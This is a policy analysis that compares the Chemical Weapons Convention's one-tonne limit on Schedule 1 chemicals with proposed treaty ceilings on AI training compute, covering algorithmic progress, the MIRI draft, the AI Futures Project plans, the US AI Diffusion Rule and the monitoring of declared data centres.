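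The estimates vary widely because the data are poor. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and few tests stay useful for long before models reach the top scores. Drawing lines through a handful of models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve 244-million-fold in a year. Some of the statistical models also assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given moment. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could lower the growth rate in the 2024 study by as much as a factor of nine.

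A comparison of two OpenAI models is easier to trust. The small model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does much better on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Epoch AI derives a rate of improvement of 2-fold to 5-fold a year from these two models.

The price of running a model has fallen much faster, but it doesn't measure training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price of reaching a given test score has dropped 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Cheaper chips and sellers' pricing explain part of this. Developers also train small models for longer so that they cost less to run, and may use 10 to 100 times more training compute to cut the compute needed for each answer tenfold. In that case the price of an answer falls while training compute rises, so a treaty body that lowered its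 training ceiling in line with chatbot prices would lower it far too fast.

Even careful lists of estimates mix the two. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three estimates of algorithmic progress, of about 3-fold to 4-fold a year. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and another comes from the prices of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

Here is what the different rates would do to a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

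| Yearly fall in compute needed | After five years, 10^24 FLOP does what now takes | Limit needed after five years | Time until the limit reaches 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 7.8 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 10^29 | 10^19 | 2 years |
| 20-fold | 3.2 × 10^30 | 3.1 × 10^17 | 1.5 years |

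The bottom rows are not forecasts. One H100 can do 3.1 × 10^17 FLOP in about five minutes, and a rate measured over two or three years of very heavy investment may not last five years. But even at 2-fold a year, a fixed limit becomes 32 times looser in five years.

### Would a ceiling slow the progress that erodes it?

There is some reason to think so. The 2024 study implied that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the source of this gain by removing well-known innovations from small models. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that others added less than another tenfold.

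Most of the remainder seems to come from improvements that help larger runs more. The biggest was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. In small experiments, the transformer needed about one eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest standard, and about one twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, small runs have gained far less from new methods than large ones, and a treaty that kept runs small would hold back some of the progress shown in the table.

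Their largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, though, and they extrapolated to 10^23. Epoch AI also suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data, including answers written by larger models. DistilBERT, an early model trained on a larger model's outputs, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability with about 3 per cent as much training compute. Under a treaty, developers could use existing large models to train small ones in the same way. This would help them catch up with the large models but would do less to help them build better ones.

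### How chemistry's list fell behind

Progress in chemistry can weaken the one-tonne rule too, because a new agent may fall outside Schedule 1. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok agents in the 1970s and 1980s, but Schedule 1 did not cover them when it took effect in 1997. One of those chemists published some of the structures in 2008, but no government formally proposed listing the agents until after the Salisbury poisoning of March 2018, perhaps partly because a public list would also publicize the formulas.

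An ordinary amendment to the Convention requires a special conference at which no State Party votes against it, followed by ratification. Article XV has a quicker procedure for technical changes, including changes to the schedules. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the Executive Council then has 90 days to recommend for or against it. If any State Party objects to the recommendation within another 90 days, the annual Conference decides.

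The Novichok proposals went all the way to the Conference:

- In October 2018 Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed an addition, and Russia followed with its own proposals in November.
- The Director-General completed the evaluations in December 2018 and January 2019.
- The Conference approved changes based on both sets of proposals on 27 November 2019.
- The Director-General notified governments on 10 December, which started a 180-day wait.
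- The changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

The quick procedure took about 20 months from the first proposal. The Convention also does not say how soon governments must declare existing work with newly listed chemicals, so the Secretariat proposed deadlines in the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). A declared laboratory already working with the new chemicals could continue as long as its government reported any relevant changes to the site by 2 October 2020. An AI treaty that lowered its threshold would need a similar rule for training runs already under way.

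In the meantime, the general purpose criterion made the Salisbury agent a chemical weapon. But until June 2020 governments did not have to declare laboratories that made the agents, and the agents did not count towards the one-tonne limit. Less than three months after the longer list took effect, Alexei Navalny's poisoners used a related agent that it did not cover.

A fixed limit keeps its meaning better for Schedule 1 chemicals than for AI training compute. New families of nerve agent have appeared decades apart, and adding one to the schedule does not change what a tonne of any other listed chemical means. Algorithmic progress, by contrast, changes what developers can do with every FLOP.

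### A backstop for AI

Scher and colleagues include a clause that resembles the general purpose criterion. Article I of their draft forbids countries from developing superintelligence "by any means", so it would cover a superintelligent system trained with 10^21 FLOP, or one that needed hardly any training compute.

The clause would be much harder to apply than its chemical counterpart. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can safely test for that. The definition also leaves out lesser dangers, such as a model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen but could not destroy humanity.

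The draft partly addresses these problems. It bars countries from permitting activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, which is a broader test. It also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser need not prove intent. But this presumption would not apply to a small, efficient run that stayed below the FLOP limits. The broader ban would therefore mainly help governments condemn a dangerous project that someone had already discovered.

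### Lowering the limit quickly

The draft deals with algorithmic progress mainly through a technical body that can change the thresholds. Its Director-General could lower a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The body could also test legally trained models to learn how much capability a given number of FLOP now produces.

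Thirty days is much better than 20 months, but either government could refuse its approval and restore the old limit. If progress were threefold each year, the two governments would have to approve a two-thirds cut in the limit every year, and each cut would outlaw projects that had been legal the year before.

Drafters could have the limit fall by a set proportion each year unless both governments agreed to hold it. A deadlock would then tighten the limit instead of loosening it. The right proportion is hard to choose, however. If the limit started at 10^24 FLOP and the schedule assumed threefold progress each year, the limit would be 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years. If progress were actually tenfold each year, the right limit would be 10^21 FLOP, and the treaty's limit would be 37 times too high. Governments could use regular tests of legal models to correct the schedule before the error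 grew that large.

A schedule of falling limits cannot continue indefinitely. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that controls on compute would probably be unworkable by the time one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A low starting limit postpones that point. If the limit starts a hundred times below the dangerous level, the margin lasts 4.2 years at threefold progress a year and two years at tenfold.

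### Slowing the research

A treaty could also try to slow algorithmic progress. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can take back a method that others have learned.

The draft's limits on general-purpose AI research cover cheaper training methods, better AI chips, and training across scattered sites. Officials would classify each restricted topic as prohibited or only monitored. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, which would keep many new discoveries out of the largest legal runs. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

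Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that a single discovery can undo years of careful limits. The 2024 study estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years' progress at the usual rate. As precedents, they cite American law, which has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret by default since 1946, and the 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed to hold off on certain risky experiments with recombinant DNA.

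The main weakness of rules restricting AI research is enforcement. The leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers by the draft's estimate, few enough to interview. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a few of them could develop a new approach on ordinary computers. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a government may be no more willing to open a secret research programme to inspection than a military data centre. If AI systems can do the research themselves, rules aimed at human researchers will achieve much less.

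Even imperfect restrictions would make the hundredfold margin last longer. If they slowed progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, it would last more than 11 years instead of 4.2. Whether the extra time is worth the loss of scientific freedom depends on how dangerous one thinks the next models will be, and people who doubt the danger will reasonably reject the restrictions.

### Testing models instead of counting FLOP

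A limit on capability would not need constant revision, because a dangerous ability stays dangerous however little compute produced it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives examples such as a system that can copy itself without help or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. But nobody has a definition of such levels that a determined developer could not get round. Governments may also disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict. Barnett points out that existing tests often miss important abilities, so it is hard to infer a level of risk from a score.

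Inspections may also come too late. The draft would let inspectors examine saved versions of a model during training and order a pause if they saw something worrying, but the developer may already have copied a dangerous model by then. Barnett notes that the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and that nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

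So tests would work better as a supplement to a FLOP limit than as a replacement for it. The limit can stop a run before it starts, and tests of the models it allows can show when it has become too loose. Testing would give reasonable warning of steady progress, but little warning of a jump like the one the transformer brought.

### Deciding when to raise the limit

Holding capability constant may not be the right aim forever. If safety research improves, or hospitals and power companies get better at resisting attacks, the world could accept more capable models. Finke therefore asks what should have to happen before countries relax a compute limit. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveys sets out specific conditions for ending it.

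Finke grades possible conditions on how well they track the real risk, how easily countries can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether they have precedents. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but tracks risk poorly. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness tracks risk best but is harder to judge. A long period without AI accidents falls between the two. It is weak evidence because a lack of accidents under strict limits does not show that faster development would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an accident.

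He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading data centre. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days.

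A government that wanted the limit gone would have a reason to reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. AI companies could spend the last year preparing to speed up development as soon as it ended. Finke responds that countries are more likely to sign and comply if they can see how the limit could end, and that requiring them to agree on the conditions guards against ones that are too lax or too strict.

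Finke's plan also needs a way to lower the limit. He accepts that AI would keep improving under a fixed compute limit. At threefold progress per year, the limit would be 243 times looser after five years and about 2,200 times looser after the two-year extension, without any vote to relax it.

Growth in the number of chips adds to the pressure on a fixed limit even if training methods don't improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind, with computing capacity doubling every six months. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Two years later it would need less than six, which would leave the leader less time to respond. In this example, the two countries can sustain the pause for only 18.9 months, or 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the exact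 figures mean little, but they suggest that five years is too long to wait for the first review. A yearly review with the power to raise or lower the limit would fit the pace of change better, and a cap on new chips would make the response time shrink more slowly.

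## Legitimate demand, permitted purposes and each country's share

A limit that officials update every year is useful only if governments accept it. Governments easily accepted the one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals because hardly anyone has a lawful reason to want that much. A ceiling on training compute would be harder to accept because companies and governments already want enormous amounts of compute.

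### The small market for Schedule 1 chemicals

Britain may exempt a few Schedule 1 products from its licensing rules if the amounts fit the stated use. The list of exemptions, in the UK National Authority's *CWC Schedule 1 Licensing Regime* (2025), gives a fair idea of civilian demand:

- medicines made from salts of HN2, the nitrogen mustard that became a cancer drug;
- saxitoxin for shellfish tests;
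- ricin, either as a toxoid (a harmless version that can still provoke an immune response) or bound permanently to laboratory test plates.

These uses need very little. A 60-gram tube of HN2 gel for skin lymphoma contains about 10 milligrams of the drug, so a tonne would supply 100 million tubes. The ricin exemption covers plates coated with up to 100 micrograms, and a tonne would coat ten billion plates at that limit.

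OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) warns that scheduled chemicals, including those in Schedules 1 and 2, can have important scientific and economic uses. But its chart counts scientific publications that mention each chemical rather than the amount used, and a chemist can write a paper about a nerve agent after making only a few milligrams of it or without making any.

Defence laboratories probably use more than hospitals, but the small withdrawals from old stockpiles suggest the one-tonne limit was more than almost every country needed.

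### The large market for training

A ceiling on training compute would have to be at or below what developers want to use, because a higher one would not slow anybody down. A national ceiling of 10^25 FLOP a year would allow a whole country about a tenth of the compute used in one of the largest training runs of early 2026. The equivalent under the Convention would be allowing each country a tenth of the Schedule 1 chemicals that one defence laboratory needs.

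Countries that have never trained a leading model also want the equipment. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an early 2025 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, projected that Malaysia's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. Operators had designed nearly half of the 2027 capacity for Nvidia's most advanced chips. India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had similar ambitions. Much of this capacity would serve inference, which a training ceiling would not limit, but a government that has paid for the chips will want to keep the option of training on them.

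Military demand is harder to measure. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted chip sales, partly to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute for frontier models with military uses, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). A government that works this hard to deny a rival compute will not readily give up its own. By contrast, many generals no longer valued chemical weapons by the time of the Convention.

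Training compute is a poor fit for the Convention's Schedule 1 criteria, which describe chemicals with "little or no use" for permitted purposes. It resembles the dangerous but commercially useful chemicals that the guidelines in NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals* assign to Schedule 3, which has no national limit.

Someone who thinks the next generation of models could kill everyone will find this comparison irrelevant, with some justification. A phosgene leak can kill thousands of people, but it can't spread around the world. If AI is that much more dangerous, a strict limit could be worthwhile even if it meant giving up a great deal. But governments would have to believe in the danger before they agreed to such a limit, whereas they could accept the one-tonne rule without worrying much about what they would lose.

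### Living off existing models

Supporters of a ceiling can reply that it would require people to give up less than it seems. A limit on training would leave existing models in use, so hospitals, programmers and students would keep what they already have. Companies could also switch chips from training to running models for customers.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* relies on this argument. The group, which forecasts AI development, published the proposal in August 2026. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Under the proposal, companies would earn money by running existing models on much of the compute they now use to develop new ones.

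Critics can answer that the value of today's models depends on their successors. Investors pay for data centres partly because they expect better models to run in them. Without retraining, a model also becomes more out of date each year, although it can look up newer information.

Falling prices are another problem. The price of reaching a given test score has recently fallen at least ninefold a year. If that continued, a company with nothing better to sell would have to sell at least nine times as much each year as the year before to keep its revenue steady. Prices would probably fall more slowly under a ceiling, but cheaper chips and more efficient software would still push them down.

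The critics' case is strongest against a limit that binds only one country. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States alone halted development, China would take about a year to catch up. American companies would then start losing customers to better Chinese models. If the same limit bound both countries, no company could win customers with a forbidden model, and existing models would hold their value for longer.

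A shared limit would still put latecomers at a disadvantage. A company that already has a leading model can keep earning money from it for years, but a country that has none would have to rent someone else's. The reply is therefore most convincing in the United States and China, and least convincing in countries like Malaysia that hoped to join them.

Continued use also keeps the chips in place. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave developers with a lot of compute they were not using to improve models. If the agreement collapsed, they could put all of it into training at once, and capabilities might advance very fast.

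### Safety research as a permitted purpose

The Convention allows armies to work with nerve agents to protect people from them. The AI counterpart would be an allowance for safety research. Some of this research requires training a model, for example when researchers give it a hidden flaw to see whether their tests can find it.

Britain's exemptions for Schedule 1 products are easy to apply because a product's form largely determines its use. Ricin permanently fixed to a test plate, for example, is useless as a weapon. The form of a training run does not determine its use in the same way. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, but it also makes it a better product.

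The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find the line between safety and capability research very hard to draw. Companies know far more about their own experiments than any official does, and most of the research will probably be a mixture of the two. So the group proposes dividing up each company's compute and using publication to remove the need for a precise line:

- at least 70 per cent would serve outside customers;
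- at least 25 per cent would go to safety research whose results the company publishes, or to outside safety organisations;
- at most 5 per cent would remain for making models more capable.

The figures are examples. The proposal is for American law, although the group considers similar measures promising for an international agreement. Outside auditors would have extensive access to each company to check how it used its compute.

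Requiring companies to publish the work they do under a safety allowance gives them less reason to misuse it. If a company used its allowance to find a cheaper way to train models, it would pay for the experiments and then have to publish the method, which its competitors could use for free. It would do better to spend that compute on real safety work. The requirement also makes auditing easier, because auditors mainly check whether the company has published its work and do not have to decide what each experiment was for.

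If a company had to release all its code, it would keep its newest models and methods out of safety experiments, and the results might not apply to the systems that matter. The group would therefore let companies get prior approval to withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and have auditors decide case by case whether to permit further omissions. The auditors would see everything and make sure that any progress in capabilities was still published.

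The safety allowance would start at about 5 per cent of compute, low enough to do little harm if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. It would rise to about 25 per cent once the arrangement seemed to work. In its forecasts, the group assumes that safety research would still advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute would, doubling the effective share for capabilities from 5 per cent to 10.

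The Convention deals with the same difficulty by counting protective work towards the one-tonne limit. A government that lies about the purpose of its nerve agent is still limited to a tonne. An AI treaty could likewise count safety training towards the national ceiling instead of exempting it, so that a developer would gain nothing by falsely labelling other training as safety work. However, laboratories would have to choose between safety research and other training, and some useful safety work would not happen.

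Requiring companies to publish more efficient training methods would remove their private advantage, but it would also help erode a FLOP ceiling. Every country, including those outside the treaty, could then get more capability from the same amount of compute. A treaty might do better to let inspectors read such results and keep them secret, although many governments would not trust foreign inspectors with them.

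A percentage limit also differs from a one-tonne limit because it rises with the amount of compute a company has. With 100,000 H100-equivalents running at half speed, a company could use about 8 × 10^25 FLOP a year under the proposal's 5 per cent limit. With ten times as many chips, it could use ten times as much. The proposal slows development compared with what a company could otherwise do, but it does not fix how much compute goes into new models.

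Companies might also disguise development as serving customers. An outside firm could use a company's model to generate training data and sell the data back to the company. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers.

The group would ideally like a limit on risk itself, with independent assessors judging, for example, whether a company's work carries less than a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month. Such a limit would reward safer methods as well as slower progress. But a government could use a subjective assessment to punish a company it disliked. That would be harder with a compute percentage that applied to every company. The Convention uses both a judgement and a numerical limit for Schedule 1 chemicals, since quantities must be justifiable and also below a tonne.

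### Equal, proportional and negotiated ceilings

The Convention sets the same one-tonne limit for every State Party, whatever its population or wealth. Tuvalu may therefore hold as much nerve agent as India, provided it can justify the amount. The world's legal maximum grows by a tonne whenever a country joins, and nobody objects to this. With 193 States Parties the maximum is 193 tonnes, and it would be 197 if the last four United Nations members outside the Convention joined.

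Countries would immediately argue over equal ceilings on training compute. If each of 193 countries could use 10^25 FLOP a year, the total would be about 1.9 × 10^27, and the United States could use about half a per cent of that total. Other ways of dividing the same total would give countries very different shares.

| Basis for the ceilings | United States' share of the total | Whom it favours |
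|---|---|---|
| The same for every country | 0.5% | Small countries |
| Population | About 4% | India and China |
| Economic output | About 26% | Rich countries |
| Existing AI data-centre capacity | More than 50% | The United States, and anyone who builds quickly before the count |

The figure for data-centre capacity comes from CSIS, which used industry data from early 2025. The American share varies about a hundredfold depending on the basis chosen.

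Equal ceilings can be set without measuring anything, and no country has to sign a document that gives it second-rate status. But they would give most of the world's allowance to countries that cannot use it. Those countries would have a strong reason to let foreign companies train there, and pooling their allowances could then defeat the purpose of a national limit. The drafters could shrink every country's ceiling as new members joined, but existing members would then have a reason to keep others out.

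Ceilings in proportion to each country's existing capacity would disrupt businesses least, so American companies might tolerate them. They would also make the present ranking of countries permanent. If governments knew in advance which year's capacity would count, they would buy more chips before then, and the negotiations would speed up the AI race. Ceilings in proportion to population would be fairer to people in poor countries, but the United States would probably not accept a quarter of China's allowance.

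The remaining option is to negotiate each country's share. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three-fifths of the battleship tonnage of the United States or Britain. The ratio reflected power more than principle, and it limited an expensive race for over a decade. But many Japanese officers resented the smaller quota, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. A negotiated split of compute would probably have to offer countries with smaller shares something in return, such as guaranteed access to the best legal models, and set a date for reconsidering the shares.

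A per-run threshold avoids most of this dispute because it applies the same rule to every developer and leaves no world total to divide. It would still burden the leading countries the most.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US AI Diffusion Rule, which President Joe Biden's administration issued in its last days in January 2025, is the closest any government has come to setting compute limits country by country. It limited exports of advanced chips, not training, and the United States imposed it on other countries without seeking their agreement. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, its aims included concentrating the largest training runs in the United States and among trusted partners, and keeping advanced chips from China.

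The rule divided countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No national limit |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Switzerland and Yemen | 49,901 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, plus exceptions |
| 3 | China, Russia and others under US arms embargoes | Effectively none |

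The rule set the Tier 2 limit at 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined computing capacity. The limit covered the period to the end of 2027, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until that period ended. Like the Convention's one-tonne limit, it was the same for every country within Tier 2, so India and Switzerland received equal allocations.

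But much of the hardware would not have counted towards a country's limit. A buyer could order up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence, and CSIS notes that these orders fell outside the limit. A government could double its country's limit by making certain commitments to the United States, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Companies that met strict security conditions could get their own allowances, up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that these allowances were also separate from the country's limit. The one-tonne rule has no such separate allowances for favoured laboratories.

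The basic allocation was also generous as a limit on training. The rule was meant to keep Tier 2 countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it put at 10^26 FLOP. But the chip limit alone would not have prevented a run of that size, because anyone who gathered all 49,901 H100-equivalents in one data centre and ran them at half speed could have finished it in about 46 days.

Yet the same number looked stingy to the countries that received it. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s are equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 13,000 of its newer GB300s. A country under a fixed limit therefore has the same total computing capacity whichever chips it buys, and it falls further behind countries that can keep buying better chips without a limit. Meanwhile, better training methods let it build more capable models with that capacity. A fixed limit can therefore become less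 effective as a safeguard while becoming more humiliating for the countries under it.

The rule was poorly received. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states, all loyal NATO members, to feel bitterly slighted, and thought some Tier 2 countries might band together to reduce their dependence on Washington. It distinguished sharply between telling countries they were unlikely to win and telling them they were not allowed to try. Rhodium Group criticised the rule for splitting the European Union's internal market. Nvidia complained that it would manipulate markets and weaken American leadership, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

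The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". The announcement only stopped enforcement. A year later the rule was still legally in effect, according to the Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

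In March 2026 officials were reviewing a possible replacement, a draft rule that would have required foreign buyers to get American licences for AI chips. Someone in the industry called it "diffusion 2.0", according to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the draft about a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

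This history is discouraging for a treaty, though not decisive. Tier 2 countries had no say in the rule. A treaty would let them bargain over their shares and would also bind the countries at the top, which might remove much of the resentment. But it would require far more of the United States, which gave up the Diffusion Rule even though the rule set no ceiling on training at home. The rule was unpopular partly because American chip makers stood to lose foreign sales, and a national training ceiling would cost the country's AI companies much more.

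On 19 November 2026 a new rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many buyers owned by American companies. It also addresses a gap that any limit on a country's chips would have. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that American export controls had not barred data centres from renting computing power to customers in restricted countries. A Chinese company could therefore train a model on chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought.

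Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. That is only about 760 H100-equivalents. The threshold applies to a customer's access to chips, whether for training a model or running one.

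## Confining large training runs to declared sites

Licences for rented chips work only if someone can find out who is using a data centre and for what. A national ceiling on training compute would require far more information, because inspectors would have to know where a country's large groups of chips are and how much of their computing is training. The case for copying the one-tonne rule therefore depends on a last premise, that countries can confine production to known places where others can observe it.

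Under the Convention, each country makes most of its Schedule 1 chemicals at one small plant. Two detailed plans for AI would confine large training runs to declared data centres instead.

### The MIRI draft's sixteen-chip rule

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without declaring them. Larger groups of chips could operate only in declared facilities. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, work on a task together or are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than that, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the rule by accident.

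Each country would have 120 days from the treaty's start to find its larger groups of chips, move them into declared facilities and send the treaty's technical body a register. The register would give the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and the country would have to update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the body certified its destruction, just as sarin trapped in a test filter still counts towards a country's stock. Otherwise a government could write off working chips as scrap and use them elsewhere.

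Owners could keep their large data centres where they are. Small groups of chips might have to move into a bigger building, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If a country had too many sites to monitor, the technical body could require the country to merge some of them.

Inspectors would then watch the declared sites continuously, in person and through tamper-proof cameras and sensors for power, heat and network traffic. Operators would need the inspectors' approval before starting larger training runs. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch it off.

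Constant observation of a private business has precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate unless a government inspector is present. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities around the world.

### Plan A's audited data centres

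The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040. In the meantime, development would continue, all AI research would become public, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders.

*Introducing Plan A* describes a plan for the United States and China to take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move almost all of them into licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each country would send auditors to the other's sites, and auditors at the chip factories would check that new chips went to whitesites too. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would continue training models at the whitesites. A shared ceiling would limit how capable the models could be, and both countries would raise it at the same time and rate.

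Plan A therefore has no fixed number like the one-tonne limit. But it depends on confinement as much as the MIRI draft does, since neither country would respect a shared ceiling if it thought the other was training better models elsewhere.

The two plans differ from the Convention in how many sites they allow, how closely others watch them, and what escapes observation.

| | Convention | MIRI draft | Plan A |
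|---|---|---|---|
| Where large-scale production may happen | One small plant per country | Any declared data centre | Any licensed data centre |
| How others observe it | Visits, about every two and a half years at the 2024 rate | Continuous monitoring | The other country's auditors, plus monitoring devices |
| What stays unmonitored | Laboratories that make under 100 grams a year | Groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents | About 1.5 per cent of existing chips, if a country hides as many as it can |

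The Convention and the MIRI draft exempt small producers by design, whereas the 1.5 per cent in Plan A is the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much a cheating country could conceal.

Relative to a national limit, the MIRI exemption is much larger than the chemical one. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to do 10^22 FLOP and two years to do 10^24, the largest run the draft allows. They assume that the chips use a coarse 8-bit number format, which doubles their maximum speed, and run at half that maximum. At that rate, the 16 chips could do about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year.

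One exempt group of chips could use a twentieth of a national ceiling of 10^25 FLOP a year. It would take more than 10,000 exempt laboratories to make a secret tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, but only 20 exempt groups of chips, together costing about $10 million at 2025 prices, to use up the compute ceiling. These groups would produce 20 modest models rather than one large one, so they could be allowed under a per-run threshold, but under a national ceiling inspectors would have to add an estimate for all the exempt chips in the country.

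### Seven hours to a forbidden run

A large declared site could break the rules very quickly. Suppose it has 100,000 H100-equivalents and runs them at 40 per cent of their top speed of about 10^15 FLOP a second. The time it needs for 10^24 FLOP is:

10^24 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 25,000 seconds

That is about seven hours. In 29 days the site could do 10^26 FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest training runs of early 2026.

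The hypothetical chemical plant was also fast, but the Convention limits the size of its vessels, so it would have needed many months to make enough for even a small arsenal. This limit causes little difficulty because testing masks takes only kilograms. But a data centre that serves millions of customers has to be large, and neither AI plan would stop it from growing.

If a country's equipment were limited tightly enough to hold it to 10^25 FLOP a year, all its hospitals, companies and programmers would have to share about 800 H100-equivalents or rent more abroad.

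Scher and colleagues considered having countries destroy their chips and dismantle the industry that makes them. A country that wanted to break out might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the benefits of running existing models justified keeping the chips and having less warning of a breakout, provided that inspectors could see what the chips were doing and governments were willing to act.

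A breach takes only hours, so any response would have to be fast. Visits every couple of years would be useless, which is why both plans need continuous monitoring. The MIRI draft suggests devices that would let its governing council disable chips remotely if inspectors could not verify compliance. But the council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block an order to switch off its own chips. The other country would then have to resort to sanctions or more forceful means. The AI Futures Project describes a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", presumably meaning that each side could destroy the other's chips if the deal collapsed.

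The danger is less immediate than the seven-hour figure implies. The developer would need to have code and data ready, and Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained with that much compute to be safe, at least with the methods of 2025. Matching the largest runs would take weeks, so other governments would have time to respond if inspectors noticed on the first day.

### Where training ends and use begins

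A laboratory makes sarin in one reaction and uses it up in another, so an inspector can record production and consumption separately. Using sarin to test a mask never creates more of it.

Training and inference overlap in reinforcement learning, because the model has to attempt tasks before the computer can adjust the model's parameters. The parameters do not change during the attempts, so the attempts count as inference under a narrow definition of training.

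Whether a training run is legal could depend on which computation inspectors count. In a hypothetical case, a model with 100 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the best tenth of them. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the attempts takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training uses six operations per parameter per token, but on only 100 billion tokens, so it takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The MIRI draft bans post-training of older models above 10^23 FLOP, so this run is legal only if inspectors count just the training.

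The draft counts reinforcement learning as training, so its limit probably includes the compute used to generate the model's attempts at tasks. A national ceiling would be clearer if its drafters explicitly included this compute.

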